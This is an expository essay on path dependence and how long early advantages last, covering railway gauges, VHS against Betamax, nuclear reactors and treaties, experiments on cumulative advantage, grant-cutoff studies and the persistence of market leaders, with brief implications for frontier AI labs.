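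Liebowitz and Margolis would expect railways to fix this once it became expensive, and the railways did. Long-distance trade grew after the Civil War, companies merged or cooperated, and the 18% rose to 42% by 1870 and 90% by 1890. The South kept its five-foot gauge longest. Over 36 hours from 31 May 1886, its railways moved the rails on 13,000 miles of track. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) shows that most of this track belonged to members of a cartel, which gave them a place to agree on a date and a way to recover the cost. Freight moved from steamships to railways, but the cartel's prices did not fall. Congress outlawed such cartels in 1890.

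Market correction therefore worked, but it needed an organisation that could make many firms move at once, and it removed the diversity of gauges without reopening the original choice. Puffert finds that wherever railways have settled on one gauge, that gauge was among the earliest in use there.

Russia also adopted a five-foot gauge in the 1840s, on the advice of the American engineer George Washington Whistler, and the former Soviet countries still use almost the same width. The American South converted after about 55 years because most of its trade ran to places with another gauge, while Russia had an enormous network of its own. Politics has since given some countries at the edge of that network reasons to switch. Ukraine was short of hundreds of locomotives after Russian attacks, HNonline.sk's *Ruské útoky na železnicu sa stupňujú* (2026) reported in September, and its 1,520-millimetre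 track limits which of its allies' engines it can use. It plans new European-gauge lines at its western borders, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Abschied von russischer Spurweite*. Lithuania is also shifting towards the European gauge, mainly so that allied armies can move faster, according to Global Railway Review's *Military mobility is reshaping Lithuania's railways* (2026).

### VHS against Betamax

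Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, a year before JVC launched VHS, but VHS won. Arthur attributed this to feedback from video rental, in which shops stocked more films for the more popular format and buyers chose the format with more films. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that VHS won because its tapes ran longer, which customers wanted, and that Betamax was not the better product for home use.

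Michael Cusumano and colleagues took a middle position in 1992. Puffert reports that they found the rental market developed only after VHS was well ahead, so rentals could have eliminated Betamax but did not determine which format won. They traced the early lead to three decisions. JVC shared its design with several large manufacturers, the VHS group quickly built a lot of factory capacity, and JVC chose a bigger cassette. Early Betamax tapes were too short to record an American football game. Other companies then joined the VHS side because they expected it to win.

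Sony lengthened its tapes, so they were only temporarily too short to record a football game, but by then companies were already choosing sides. Liebowitz argues that VHS's bigger cassette was a permanent advantage, since it allowed a better picture for any given playing time. Either way, both companies planned carefully, and Sony might easily have avoided its misjudgement. The case is good evidence that the choice of partners can matter more than a year's lead, but poor evidence of long lock-in, because DVDs replaced VHS about 20 years after VHS won.

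### Light-water reactors

Light-water reactors use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. They make up more than four fifths of the world's nuclear generating capacity. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan traced their lead to the US Navy, which needed a compact reactor for submarines and paid to develop this type in the early 1950s. The American government then wanted to quickly show the world a peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the naval design was ready. The country's first full-scale civilian power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor that came out of the naval programme.

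In Cowan's account, engineers learned from each light-water plant how to build the next one better, so light water remained the rational choice even though other designs might have become better with equal development. The Navy had good reasons for choosing light water. It also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, but had trouble with it and replaced it with a light-water one. The outcome was contingent because the needs of submarines settled the design of power stations, which do not have to be small.

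Critics can make the usual objection that nobody knows how good an undeveloped design would have been. They can also point to Britain and France, whose governments spent years developing gas-cooled reactors. France switched to light water at the end of the 1960s, and Britain chose it for the Sizewell B station, which opened in 1995. These decisions are strong evidence that light water was the better purchase by then, but they don't show whether its design was inherently better or had just been developed more. Cowan's theory also predicts the switch.

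Sponsors did subsidise early adopters, as Liebowitz and Margolis say they should. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but they were sponsoring the reactor type that already led. Canada kept its own heavy-water design because its government continued to back it, so a national sponsor could preserve an alternative even though that alternative did not become dominant worldwide.

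### Britain's coal wagons

Law can lock in a bad arrangement as firmly as a technical standard can. British coal mines owned many of the small wagons that carried their coal by rail, which suited everyone in the mid-nineteenth century. By the early twentieth, the wagons were old and inefficient. Peter Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimated that replacing them with large modern ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and yielded a social return of about 24%. But regulations obliged the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners high compensation, and no railway would save much until most of the old wagons had gone.

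The wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the mines and the railways after the Second World War, and were replaced soon afterwards. The case may be the best candidate for a remediable inefficiency, but it qualifies only if changing the law earlier would have cost less than the savings, which Scott did not calculate.

### Nuclear weapons: a list fixed by date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

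The negotiators accepted the existing set of nuclear powers, so the contingency lies in which countries had tested by then. China qualified by little more than two years. India already had a plant for extracting plutonium, and its leading nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, said in 1964 that India could explode a device within about 18 months of deciding to. Its government held off testing until 1974. If India had tested in 1966, the negotiators would have had to either admit a sixth country or choose a date that openly excluded India.

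The list has not changed in 58 years. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five has a veto. The treaty has been less successful at preserving their monopoly on nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested them, and Israel almost certainly has them. In 2008 India also recovered some of what it had lost by being off the list, when the countries that control nuclear exports exempted it from a rule that had cut it off from most civil nuclear trade.

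Before Britain became one of the five, the United States had cut it off from nuclear weapons information. British scientists had worked on the American wartime bomb project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that cooperation would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Congress did not know about the agreement, and American officials had misfiled their copy. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill later that the act would not have passed if he had known about the agreement. A spy scandal in Canada had hardened opinion that year, so Congress might have passed something similar anyway.

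Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, tested one in 1952 and exploded hydrogen bombs in 1957. In 1958, after 12 years of exclusion, Congress allowed sharing with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. A country therefore had to show it could manage without American help before it could receive any. Only Britain met this condition, partly because its scientists had brought home what they learned during the war.

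### Satellites, a space station and telegraph cables

Intelsat, the consortium that 11 countries created in 1964 to run international communications satellites, began under American control, largely because no other Western country could launch such satellites at the time. Comsat, the American member, held about 61% of the shares and managed the system. But the founding rules were temporary, and the permanent ones, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and limited any member to 40% of the votes. The American share kept falling as other countries' traffic grew.

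American control over rockets provoked a stronger reaction. When France and West Germany needed American rockets to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States agreed only on the condition that the two countries not use the satellites commercially. The condition strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and went on to lead the commercial launch market.

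China's exclusion from the International Space Station seems to fit the same pattern, although China would probably have built its own station anyway. The partners signed their agreement in 1998 without China, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval. China completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022, but its crewed space programme had aimed to build one since 1992. The exclusion mainly removed a cheaper option that might have led China to delay its own station.

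Britain's control of telegraph cables lasted longer. In a blog post comparing it with AI, Reddy notes that a rival network would have needed landing rights, relay stations and repair ships, which Britain controlled through its industry and empire. At the start of the First World War, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, forcing German messages onto routes where the British could read or block them. Britain's lead owed little to accident, so it is better evidence about how control ends than about how it begins. Reddy attributes the decline of that lead to radio and to rival cables, which other states had more reason to build once they saw the danger of depending on Britain. By the late 1920s, short-wave radio was so much cheaper that the British government arranged a merger between the cable companies and their radio competitor.

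### Why some lists last and others break

| Case | Early event | How long the result lasted | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Teachers adopted Remington's layout for touch typing | Over 130 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Five-foot gauge in the American South | Engineers chose a round number | About 55 years | A cartel converted together |
| VHS | JVC recruited more partners and used longer tapes | About 20 years | DVD |
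| Light-water reactors | The US Navy needed a submarine reactor | About 70 years so far | Nothing yet |
| British coal wagons | Mines owned the wagons | About a century | Nationalisation |
| Nuclear-weapon states | Five countries had tested by 1967 | 58 years so far | Others built weapons, but the list stands |
| US nuclear secrecy towards Britain | Congress did not know of a wartime agreement | 12 years | Britain built its own bombs |
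| US majority in Intelsat | Founding shares favoured the US | About 9 years | Members renegotiated |
| China outside the space station | The partners left it out | Still in force | China built its own |
| British telegraph cables | No clear accident | About 50 years | Radio and rival routes |

Legal protection helps most when the people who benefit from a rule can veto changes to it. The five nuclear-weapon states have that veto. Comsat did not, because Intelsat's founders had promised to renegotiate. The McMahon Act was an ordinary law that Congress could amend once its interests changed.

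It is harder to keep a country from gaining a capability than from gaining a legal status. India could build a bomb, but doing so could not make it one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises. Britain, China and the European countries wanted a capability and could afford to develop it themselves. The strong rivals that governments most want to exclude are also the most likely to succeed alone. Companies are easier to keep out because they need a return on their money. Canon and Nikon eventually gave up on EUV, while a government in their position might have kept paying. Restrictions on AI chips are meant to block a capability, so Britain's exclusion is a closer precedent for them than the treaty's list.

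New technology breaks a barrier only if it removes the need for whatever the barrier protects. Radio carried messages without cables, and DVDs carried films without tapes. QWERTY survived the move to computers, which have no typebars, because typists kept the habits they had learned on typewriters.

### The trouble with famous cases

Ten well-known cases cannot show how often the effects of early accidents last, because most became well known for what happened afterwards. David said his own account "does not establish how much of the world works this way". Suppose 1,000 industries each had an early accident, and the effects lasted in 50. If historians write about all 50, and about another 50 in which the effects faded, a reader will conclude that the effects last in half of such cases, when the true figure is 5%.

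Critics also choose their examples by outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis list cases of better products replacing older ones, such as PCs replacing mainframes and computers replacing typewriters, which proves only that turnover happens. Among the political cases, the bias probably makes barriers look too weak. Historians have little to write about a country that was shut out, could not afford an alternative and gave up, whereas a British nuclear bomb or a Chinese space station attracts attention.

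Research on North American gauges partly avoids the problem by counting the mileage of every gauge, including those that disappeared. But few people would have studied gauge if Stephenson's had not survived. To estimate fairly how often early leads last, researchers would need a list of leaders made before anyone knew which would survive, or an experiment that assigns early advantages at random.

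## Experiments on early advantage

When researchers assign an early advantage at random, the people who get it are on average no better at the start than those who don't, so a later gap between the groups comes from the advantage itself. Experiments also avoid the selection bias in famous historical cases. If a funding agency funds every application above a certain score, the result is close to random assignment near the cut-off, because applicants just above and just below it differ mainly by luck.

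### The same songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site sent the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads, so each world was a separate run of the same market, with the same songs and the same kind of audience.

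Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did among people who chose independently, and it was harder to predict which songs would be popular. Watts later reported that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects grew in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Arthur's model predicts this, because stronger feedback gives early luck more influence. But the best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

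Participants could take part only once, and no band could advertise. Salganik and colleagues thought social influence would be stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. They may be right, but the owner of a good product can also use advertising to recover from an unlucky start.

*Leading the Herd Astray* tested the effect of misleading popularity information in another online music market, with 12,207 participants. Some of them saw an inverted ranking, with the least popular songs at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The inverted ranking therefore did the most lasting damage to songs that were good but not outstanding.

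### An inferior platform with a head start

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested a stronger claim in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), that a market can get stuck on a worse product because that product came first. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 participants played in groups of four. Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers, and a player earned more if more players of the other type chose the same platform. Each market lasted 15 periods, and only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five.

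The players never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty of these markets, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). When the better platform charged a higher entry fee, it gained users more slowly but still had 90% of the market after four periods.

The players could have got stuck on the worse platform. In one version of the game, each player earned 9 points after fees if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one, while a player who moved alone earned only 1, so nobody could gain by leaving the worse platform first. But the players knew all the payoffs in advance, could switch every period for free, and had only three other people to coordinate with. Farrell and Saloner's theory suggests that under conditions like these, an industry escapes an inferior standard.

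Bozzo (2009) objected on an economics blog that the experiment left out the central features of David's and Arthur's accounts. Payoffs depended only on which platform each of the four players was using at the time, so five periods of monopoly made the first platform no better or cheaper. Customers also did not arrive in random order. The objection is sound. The experiment shows that a small, well-informed group can recover from a bad start by coordinating, but it doesn't test whether the group could do so if an early lead improved the leading product.

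Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 48 Norwegian students and got almost the same result. With another 60 students, they raised one payoff in each version of the game, the reward for being the only player of your type on a platform with both players of the other type, such as a lone seller facing two buyers. All four players still did best together on the better platform, but coordination broke down. In the version with fees of 2 and 5 points, fewer than 30% of choices in the last ten periods were for the better platform. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, had earlier found that the better platform's share stalled at 50% to 60% in one such game.

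The players did not settle on the worse platform, so these failures were not lock-in. In the last round of play, 27% changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. A head start for the worse platform still made players 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the raised payoffs. The effect was 9 points under the original payoffs, but the evidence for it was weaker.

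### Small boosts on real websites

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave random boosts to real people and projects on four websites. The table combines sample sizes quoted in Healy's *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014) with results from *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a press account of the study.

| Website | Sample | Random boost | Measure of later success | Without boost | With boost |
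|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A donation | Another donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | Rated "very helpful" after two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 very productive editors | An award | Another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | Another signature | 52% | 66% |

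The counts of later success exclude the boosts themselves, and the gaps lasted until each study ended. Kickstarter projects given a boost attracted 2.49 further donations on average, compared with 1.11 for those without one. That is a large effect for a small gift, but it doesn't measure whether projects reached their goals.

The researchers then tested whether a larger boost had a larger effect. They gave some new Kickstarter projects nothing, others 1% of their funding goal from one donor, and others 4% from four donors. In these groups, 32%, 74% and 87% of projects, respectively, received further funding. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the last two was not. Van de Rijt and his colleagues concluded that early advantages have decreasing returns and that luck alone probably cannot produce extreme inequality.

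The evidence for decreasing returns is weaker than it looks. The measure can't go above 100%, so a project that already has a 74% chance has little room to improve. The larger boost cut the share of projects that got nothing more from 26% to 13%. A bigger sample might have confirmed this difference.

The petition result was uncertain because the gap in average signatures, 2.32 against 1.74, could have been chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, wrote 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported them. Excluding people who signed several of the petitions, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 for petitions with the smallest boost to 0.81 for those with the largest. The effect was real but tiny, at about one new signature for every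 150 early ones. None of the petitions had enough signatures to reach the website's list of popular petitions, so the experiment did not test the effect of the extra visibility that popularity often brings.

*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) notes that in these experiments an early success multiplied the later rate of success by a roughly constant factor. The gap between lucky and unlucky people therefore widened at a steady rate, which fits the simple urn model better than Arthur's winner-takes-all model.

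### Grants just above and below the line

A Dutch grant programme for young scientists provides a longer test with much more money. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied recent PhDs who applied to the national research council for a €250,000 grant. Reviewers scored the applications, and every winner scored higher than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers, whose earlier publications and citations were similar.

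Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. The gap was only €40,000 after four years. The winners were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years later (28% versus 19%). No similar gap appeared between other neighbouring ranks, so the difference probably came from the grant.

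The winners' research explains little of their later success in winning grants, because they did not publish more papers or attract more citations than their earlier records would predict. Bol and colleagues think that reviewers treated the first grant as a mark of quality, although the money may also have given winners time to write better applications.

The losers were also less likely to apply for the next big grant. Only 40% did, compared with 59% of the winners, and 10% won one, compared with 26%. Among those who applied, 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won, closing a little under a third of the gap.

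The evidence from the United States at first seems to show the opposite. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant, averaging $1.3 million over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed one. In the next five years, 16.1% of the near-misses' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near-misses received $0.29 million less NIH funding per person in those five years, but the difference disappeared in the following five.

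The comparison covers only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it for good by 12.6 percentage points. The near-misses who stayed may therefore have been stronger scientists to begin with. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 near-misses, and half of each group will do strong work whatever happens. If every winner stays but 20 of the 50 weaker near-misses leave, then 50 of the remaining 80 near-misses (63%) are strong, compared with 50% of the winners, even though nobody has improved.

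Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the least successful winners from the sample until both groups had lost the same share of their members. The near-misses still did better, so Wang's team concluded that failure had probably improved the people who persevered.

A much larger replication casts doubt on that conclusion. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both studies with more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in Canada and Europe. Early funding predicted later funding everywhere, but they found little robust evidence that failure makes researchers stronger. RoRI, the institute that ran the study, says in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* that the near-misses' better citation record probably reflects who chose to apply again, since people whose research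 had gone well after the rejection were more likely to reapply.

The replication also explains the Dutch result differently, attributing most of the advantage to early winners applying more often rather than to reviewers favouring them. Science|Business reports that 26% of early winners won funding later, compared with 15% of early losers, but those figures cover all applicants, so the gap partly reflects real differences in quality.

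In *Science Utopia* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the scientists, all applicants near the cut-off applied again, and narrow winners had no detectable advantage in funding over the next three simulated years. This lends only mild support to the idea that discouragement accounts for much of the effect, because the estimate is imprecise and the simulated scientists had no careers at stake.

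### Early money for companies

The closest evidence on firms, rather than scientists, comes from the US Department of Energy's grants to small businesses. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used the department's private rankings to compare applicants on either side of the funding cutoff. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue, and helped most where companies had the hardest time raising money. The second-stage grant, worth up to $1 million, had no measurable effect on venture capital.

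Howell concluded that investors probably did not take the grant itself as a sign of quality, although reviewers in the Netherlands may have treated grants that way. The companies used the money to build prototypes, which let them show investors that the technology worked. An early grant of this kind gives good companies a chance to prove themselves and helps investors identify the bad ones.

Early money was also only loosely tied to later success, since about 81% of the grant winners still raised no venture capital. Howell compared small firms' chances of raising any, which is very different from determining which firm leads an industry. Howell also could not observe how much a rival's grant hurt the companies that missed out.

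### Bombed cities and wartime laboratories

Researchers can follow places for longer than companies. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) used the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether a city's size depends on its history. The bombing hit 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Most of the cities returned to their former rank within about 15 years. If size depended mainly on an early lead, the badly damaged cities should have fallen permanently behind less damaged ones.

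Davis and Weinstein concluded that lasting features of the land, such as harbours and plains, largely determine where cities grow, while increasing returns make large cities larger. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that any large shock can rearrange an industry or a country. But the wartime bombing of Japan did not destroy everything that had made its cities attractive. Many survivors came back, owners still held their land, and people expected Osaka to be a great city again, which may have helped it recover.

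A wartime programme in the United States had a more lasting effect. In *America, Jump-Started*, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies to work on radar, electronics and other military technologies. They compared patenting before and after the war across places and technologies that got different amounts of the money. The places that got more became centres for those technologies, with more high-tech companies and jobs, and kept their advantage until at least the 1970s, long after the office closed.

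The office chose laboratories that could deliver quickly, so some of the places it funded might have prospered anyway, although their earlier patenting gives a way to check this. The Cold War also brought new military research money, often to the same institutions. Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence mainly to researchers and companies gathering where others already worked. If continued government spending contributed more than they think, the advantage lasted partly because its original cause never fully stopped.

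### Why early luck lasts in some cases and fades in others

Much of the disagreement arises because quality was easier to judge in some experiments than in others. Players in the platform experiment could read the payoffs before they started, and the worse platform lost its lead. Listeners could hear a song for themselves but were still somewhat influenced by others' choices, so luck determined the rankings of middling songs but not those of the best and worst. Crowdfunding donors could judge a project only by its promises, and a single earlier donor greatly raised a project's chance of attracting more.

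AI firms face both situations at different times. A business choosing a model today can try several on its own work and compare the results, so a lead based only on luck is fragile. An investor in a new lab with no product has little to judge except the founders and the names of other investors. Luck should therefore matter more in a lab's first funding rounds than in its later sales.

The lasting effect of a shock or boost seems to depend more on what it changes than on its size. The bombing of Japan was a far larger shock than a €250,000 grant, but cities rebuilt what they had lost, while the grant kept some scientists in competitions that others left. The wartime research programme was also large, and it created teams and companies that attracted others. By this reasoning, an AI lab that loses a year's supply of chips may recover if its researchers, customers and investors expect it to,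 but a lab whose researchers leave for a rival may not.

The effect of early luck also depends on whether the loser can try again. A rejected scientist can usually apply for something else, and the Dutch evidence suggests that many who didn't would have done better if they had. A startup that fails to raise a funding round may run out of money within months, before it can try again. Early luck should matter most for independent labs in that position and least for labs inside a profitable company like Google, which can fund another attempt itself.

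### The distance from a grant to a frontier lab

Each of these studies compares many cases that barely affect one another. One scientist's grant does not noticeably reduce the chances of thousands of others. But there are only a few frontier labs, so funding one makes chips and researchers more expensive for the rest, which can respond by raising more money. That leaves no unaffected lab to use as a comparison.

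An average from a large group also can't show what happened to any one member. In the Dutch study, 26% of narrow winners and 10% of narrow losers later won a mid-career grant. If the first grant never hurt anyone's chances, about ten of every 26 successful winners would have succeeded without it, but nobody can say which ten. Researchers asking whether a particular lab owes its position to an early investor face the same problem with far fewer cases, so they have to look for direct evidence about that investment.

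The sums in these studies are so much smaller than those in frontier AI that even the direction of some results may not carry over. Mowshowitz's estimate of the money Anthropic has raised, $141 billion, is almost a million times the size of Howell's first-stage grant. On Kickstarter, the first donor helped most and further donations helped less. But training a frontier model has a minimum cost, and money that falls short of it may buy very little. For a lab near that minimum, the last part of a funding round could matter more than the first.

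The website experiments ended within months, and the Dutch study followed grants for eight years and careers for up to 16. Only the two studies of places cover the decades that a lock-in of frontier AI would have to last, and their results conflict.

Some research funders now draw lots among applications close to the cut-off, a practice RoRI calls partial randomisation. A government that gives computing time to startups and universities could do the same and follow the winners and losers for ten years. This would give better evidence on how much an early allocation of compute helps small newcomers, though at a scale well below the frontier.

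## Statistics on how long market leaders last

In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* looked up the positions of 25 American brands that had led their product categories in 1923, which is close to the list of past leaders that a fair estimate of persistence needs. Nineteen were still first, including Gillette razors, Campbell's soup and Wrigley chewing gum, and only one had dropped out of the top three. Researchers often cited the result as evidence that the first company into a market keeps it.

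The record of the 1923 market leaders is weak evidence that being first gives a company a lasting lead. The 25 categories were a selected group with unusually stable market shares, and most of the 1923 leaders had not been first. Gillette, for example, began selling safety razors in 1903, 27 years after a brand called Star.

### First companies and early leaders

Most research on pioneers relied on PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses. The data suggested that pioneers held about 29% of their markets on average. But the database left out companies that had failed, and 52% of the businesses in it described themselves as "one of the pioneers". Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid both problems by reading what reporters and industry experts had written while each product was new. They studied 50 product categories and, in 36 of them, identified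 both the first firm to sell the product and the early leader, meaning the firm with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Self-described pioneers in PIMS | First firms to sell | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling under their original brand | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market when studied | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

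Survivor bias explains about half of the gap between 29% and 10%. Seventeen of the 36 first firms had disappeared from their markets, so their share was zero. The other 19 averaged 19%. The rest of the gap probably comes largely from misclassification, because people at successful latecomers tend to remember their firms as pioneers. About 30 manufacturers were already in the office copier market when Xerox entered it in 1959, though many people think Xerox created it. Sony and JVC, which competed in home video in the 1970s, both came after Ampex, which sold the first video recorder in 1963.

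The sample favoured pioneers, if anything. Golder and Tellis took 12 categories from the *Advertising Age* list and chose seven more because they had a famous pioneer, such as Polaroid. They also left out product types that never caught on, whose pioneers presumably did badly. Even so, in the categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years, often while the market was still small.

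Early leaders, the firms ahead when a market takes off, entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, or five years after in the post-war categories. When Golder and Tellis checked, 19 of the 36 still led, often decades later. This does not show that it is better to wait, because early leaders have by definition already beaten their rivals, and the study does not count the latecomers that entered at the same time and failed. Golder and Tellis attribute these firms' success to their willingness to commit large resources when the market took off. If so, an accident that determines who can raise money at that point should matter more than one that determines who sells first.

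### What chance alone would give

A firm may lead its market for decades even if nothing favours it over its challengers. Economists have long disagreed about whether leadership lasts. Followers of the business historian Alfred Chandler stress the superior abilities of leading firms, while followers of Joseph Schumpeter expect newcomers to overthrow them. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, pointed out that neither side had said how long a leader would last if nothing favoured either the leader or its challengers. Without that benchmark, the two sides can disagree about whether 20 years is a long time to lead.

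Sutton's benchmark is Arthur's random walk without the barriers, so the gap between the top two firms is always as likely to widen as to narrow. Such gaps close surprisingly slowly. If two people toss a fair coin every day for 20 years, with one scoring a point for heads and the other for tails, whoever leads after ten years has an even chance of staying ahead throughout the next ten.

Sutton compared this benchmark with the market shares of leading firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to escalators, between 1974 and 1999. Japan suited the test because its large firms rarely merged. Sutton used the size of yearly changes in market share in each industry to simulate how often the second firm would overtake the first by chance.

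| Years from the start | Industries where the second firm had overtaken the first | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 |

After 15 years, the original leader had stayed ahead of its nearest rival in 34 industries, compared with about 30 expected by chance. The number of overtakings was within the range that chance could produce (9.4 to 18.9). Sutton repeated the comparison from several starting dates, and in two of the four cases there were too few overtakings for chance to be a likely explanation.

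Another test does not require an estimate of volatility. If market shares follow a random walk, two firms that have drawn level have an even chance of crossing again in the second half of the remaining period, at any level of volatility. Eighteen industries had enough data, so about nine should have had such a crossing, but only five did. Under a random walk, five or fewer industries would have one about 5% of the time. The published version of the study, Sutton (2007), concludes that leaders in at least some industries last longer than a random walk predicts.

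These results make long leadership weak evidence of lock-in. In a random walk, a lucky gain in market share can last for decades because the gap between firms has no tendency to return to its starting size, even though nothing protects the gain from later losses.

Sutton found no single mechanism behind the extra persistence. Cash register and margarine makers both constantly launched new products. Market shares in cash registers swung widely as each firm in turn gained a technical advantage, while margarine makers copied each other's successes so quickly that their shares hardly moved. Japanese brewers competed for years over new bottles and cans, which had little effect on their shares. Then Asahi, the fourth-largest, launched a dry beer in the 1980s, its rivals responded slowly, and it rose to second place. Sutton doubts that an outsider could have predicted this from measurable features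 of the industry, since it depended on what the rivals believed about the new beer.

The Japanese data stop in 1999. *Trends in national and local market concentration in Japan* (Kikuchi, 2024) finds that Japanese industries have become more concentrated nationally since the mid-1990s, as they have in the United States. Leaders may now be more secure than Sutton's figures suggest, although concentration can also rise while the leaders change.

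### IBM and the next kind of computer

Statistics on a single product don't show when a leader keeps its market but the market itself becomes less important. IBM was a typical early leader. Remington Rand sold the first commercial computer in 1951, to the US Census Bureau. IBM sold its first computer in 1953 and dominated the industry by 1955. It still dominated large computers decades later, but that market had become less important.

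Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, examined 30 years of the computer industry's history and concluded that the important competition was between platforms, not firms. A platform is a stable set of hardware and software on which customers build their own programs. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was the first major one. Customers who had written programs for it had good reason to buy IBM's next machine, the feedback that Arthur described.

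The successful challenge to IBM came through what Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect entry. A new platform develops in a segment where the established leader has no customers, then competes in the leader's own market once the platform is good enough. Hobbyists built the first personal computers around cheap microprocessors, and few people expected these machines to replace anything IBM sold. Nvidia later took a similar route, selling graphics chips for video games long before anyone used them to train large AI models.

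IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981 and had 26% of it by 1983. To move quickly, it had bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, so other companies could buy the same parts and build compatible machines. By 1986, these companies were selling more than half of all IBM-compatible computers. Golder and Tellis still list IBM as the market leader in about 1990, but Intel and Microsoft controlled the key components.

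*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) uses IBM and Microsoft to illustrate how often dominant firms fail to dominate the next technological era, even though they have every incentive to try. In 1987 IBM launched a personal computer that could not run many existing programs, because its other divisions wanted small machines to fit in with their large ones. Microsoft later made a similar mistake by giving its web browser to the managers of its existing software, who ran it as an accessory to Windows.

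### How much of the correction was the market's own

Liebowitz and Margolis count the replacement of mainframes by personal computers as a success for market competition. But the US government also bought many of the first computers, paid for much of the early research, and sued IBM, AT&T and Microsoft. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, gives American antitrust policy much of the credit, arguing that the government opened markets to newcomers by pushing IBM to sell its software separately from its machines and by breaking up AT&T.

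Frey contrasts this with Japan, where the *keiretsu*, groups of companies with close long-term ties, coordinated much of the economy. This worked well while progress meant refining existing products, and by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. It worked badly once the most important innovations were in software, which required many firms to try different things.

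Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, argues that competition would have produced most of these changes anyway. IBM's rivals were selling equipment that ran IBM's bundled software without paying for it, so IBM had a commercial reason to charge for software separately. Langlois accepts that the threat of prosecution may have made the change happen sooner. He also argues that IBM let Microsoft and Intel control the key parts of the personal computer because it thought the product was minor, not because it feared the courts.

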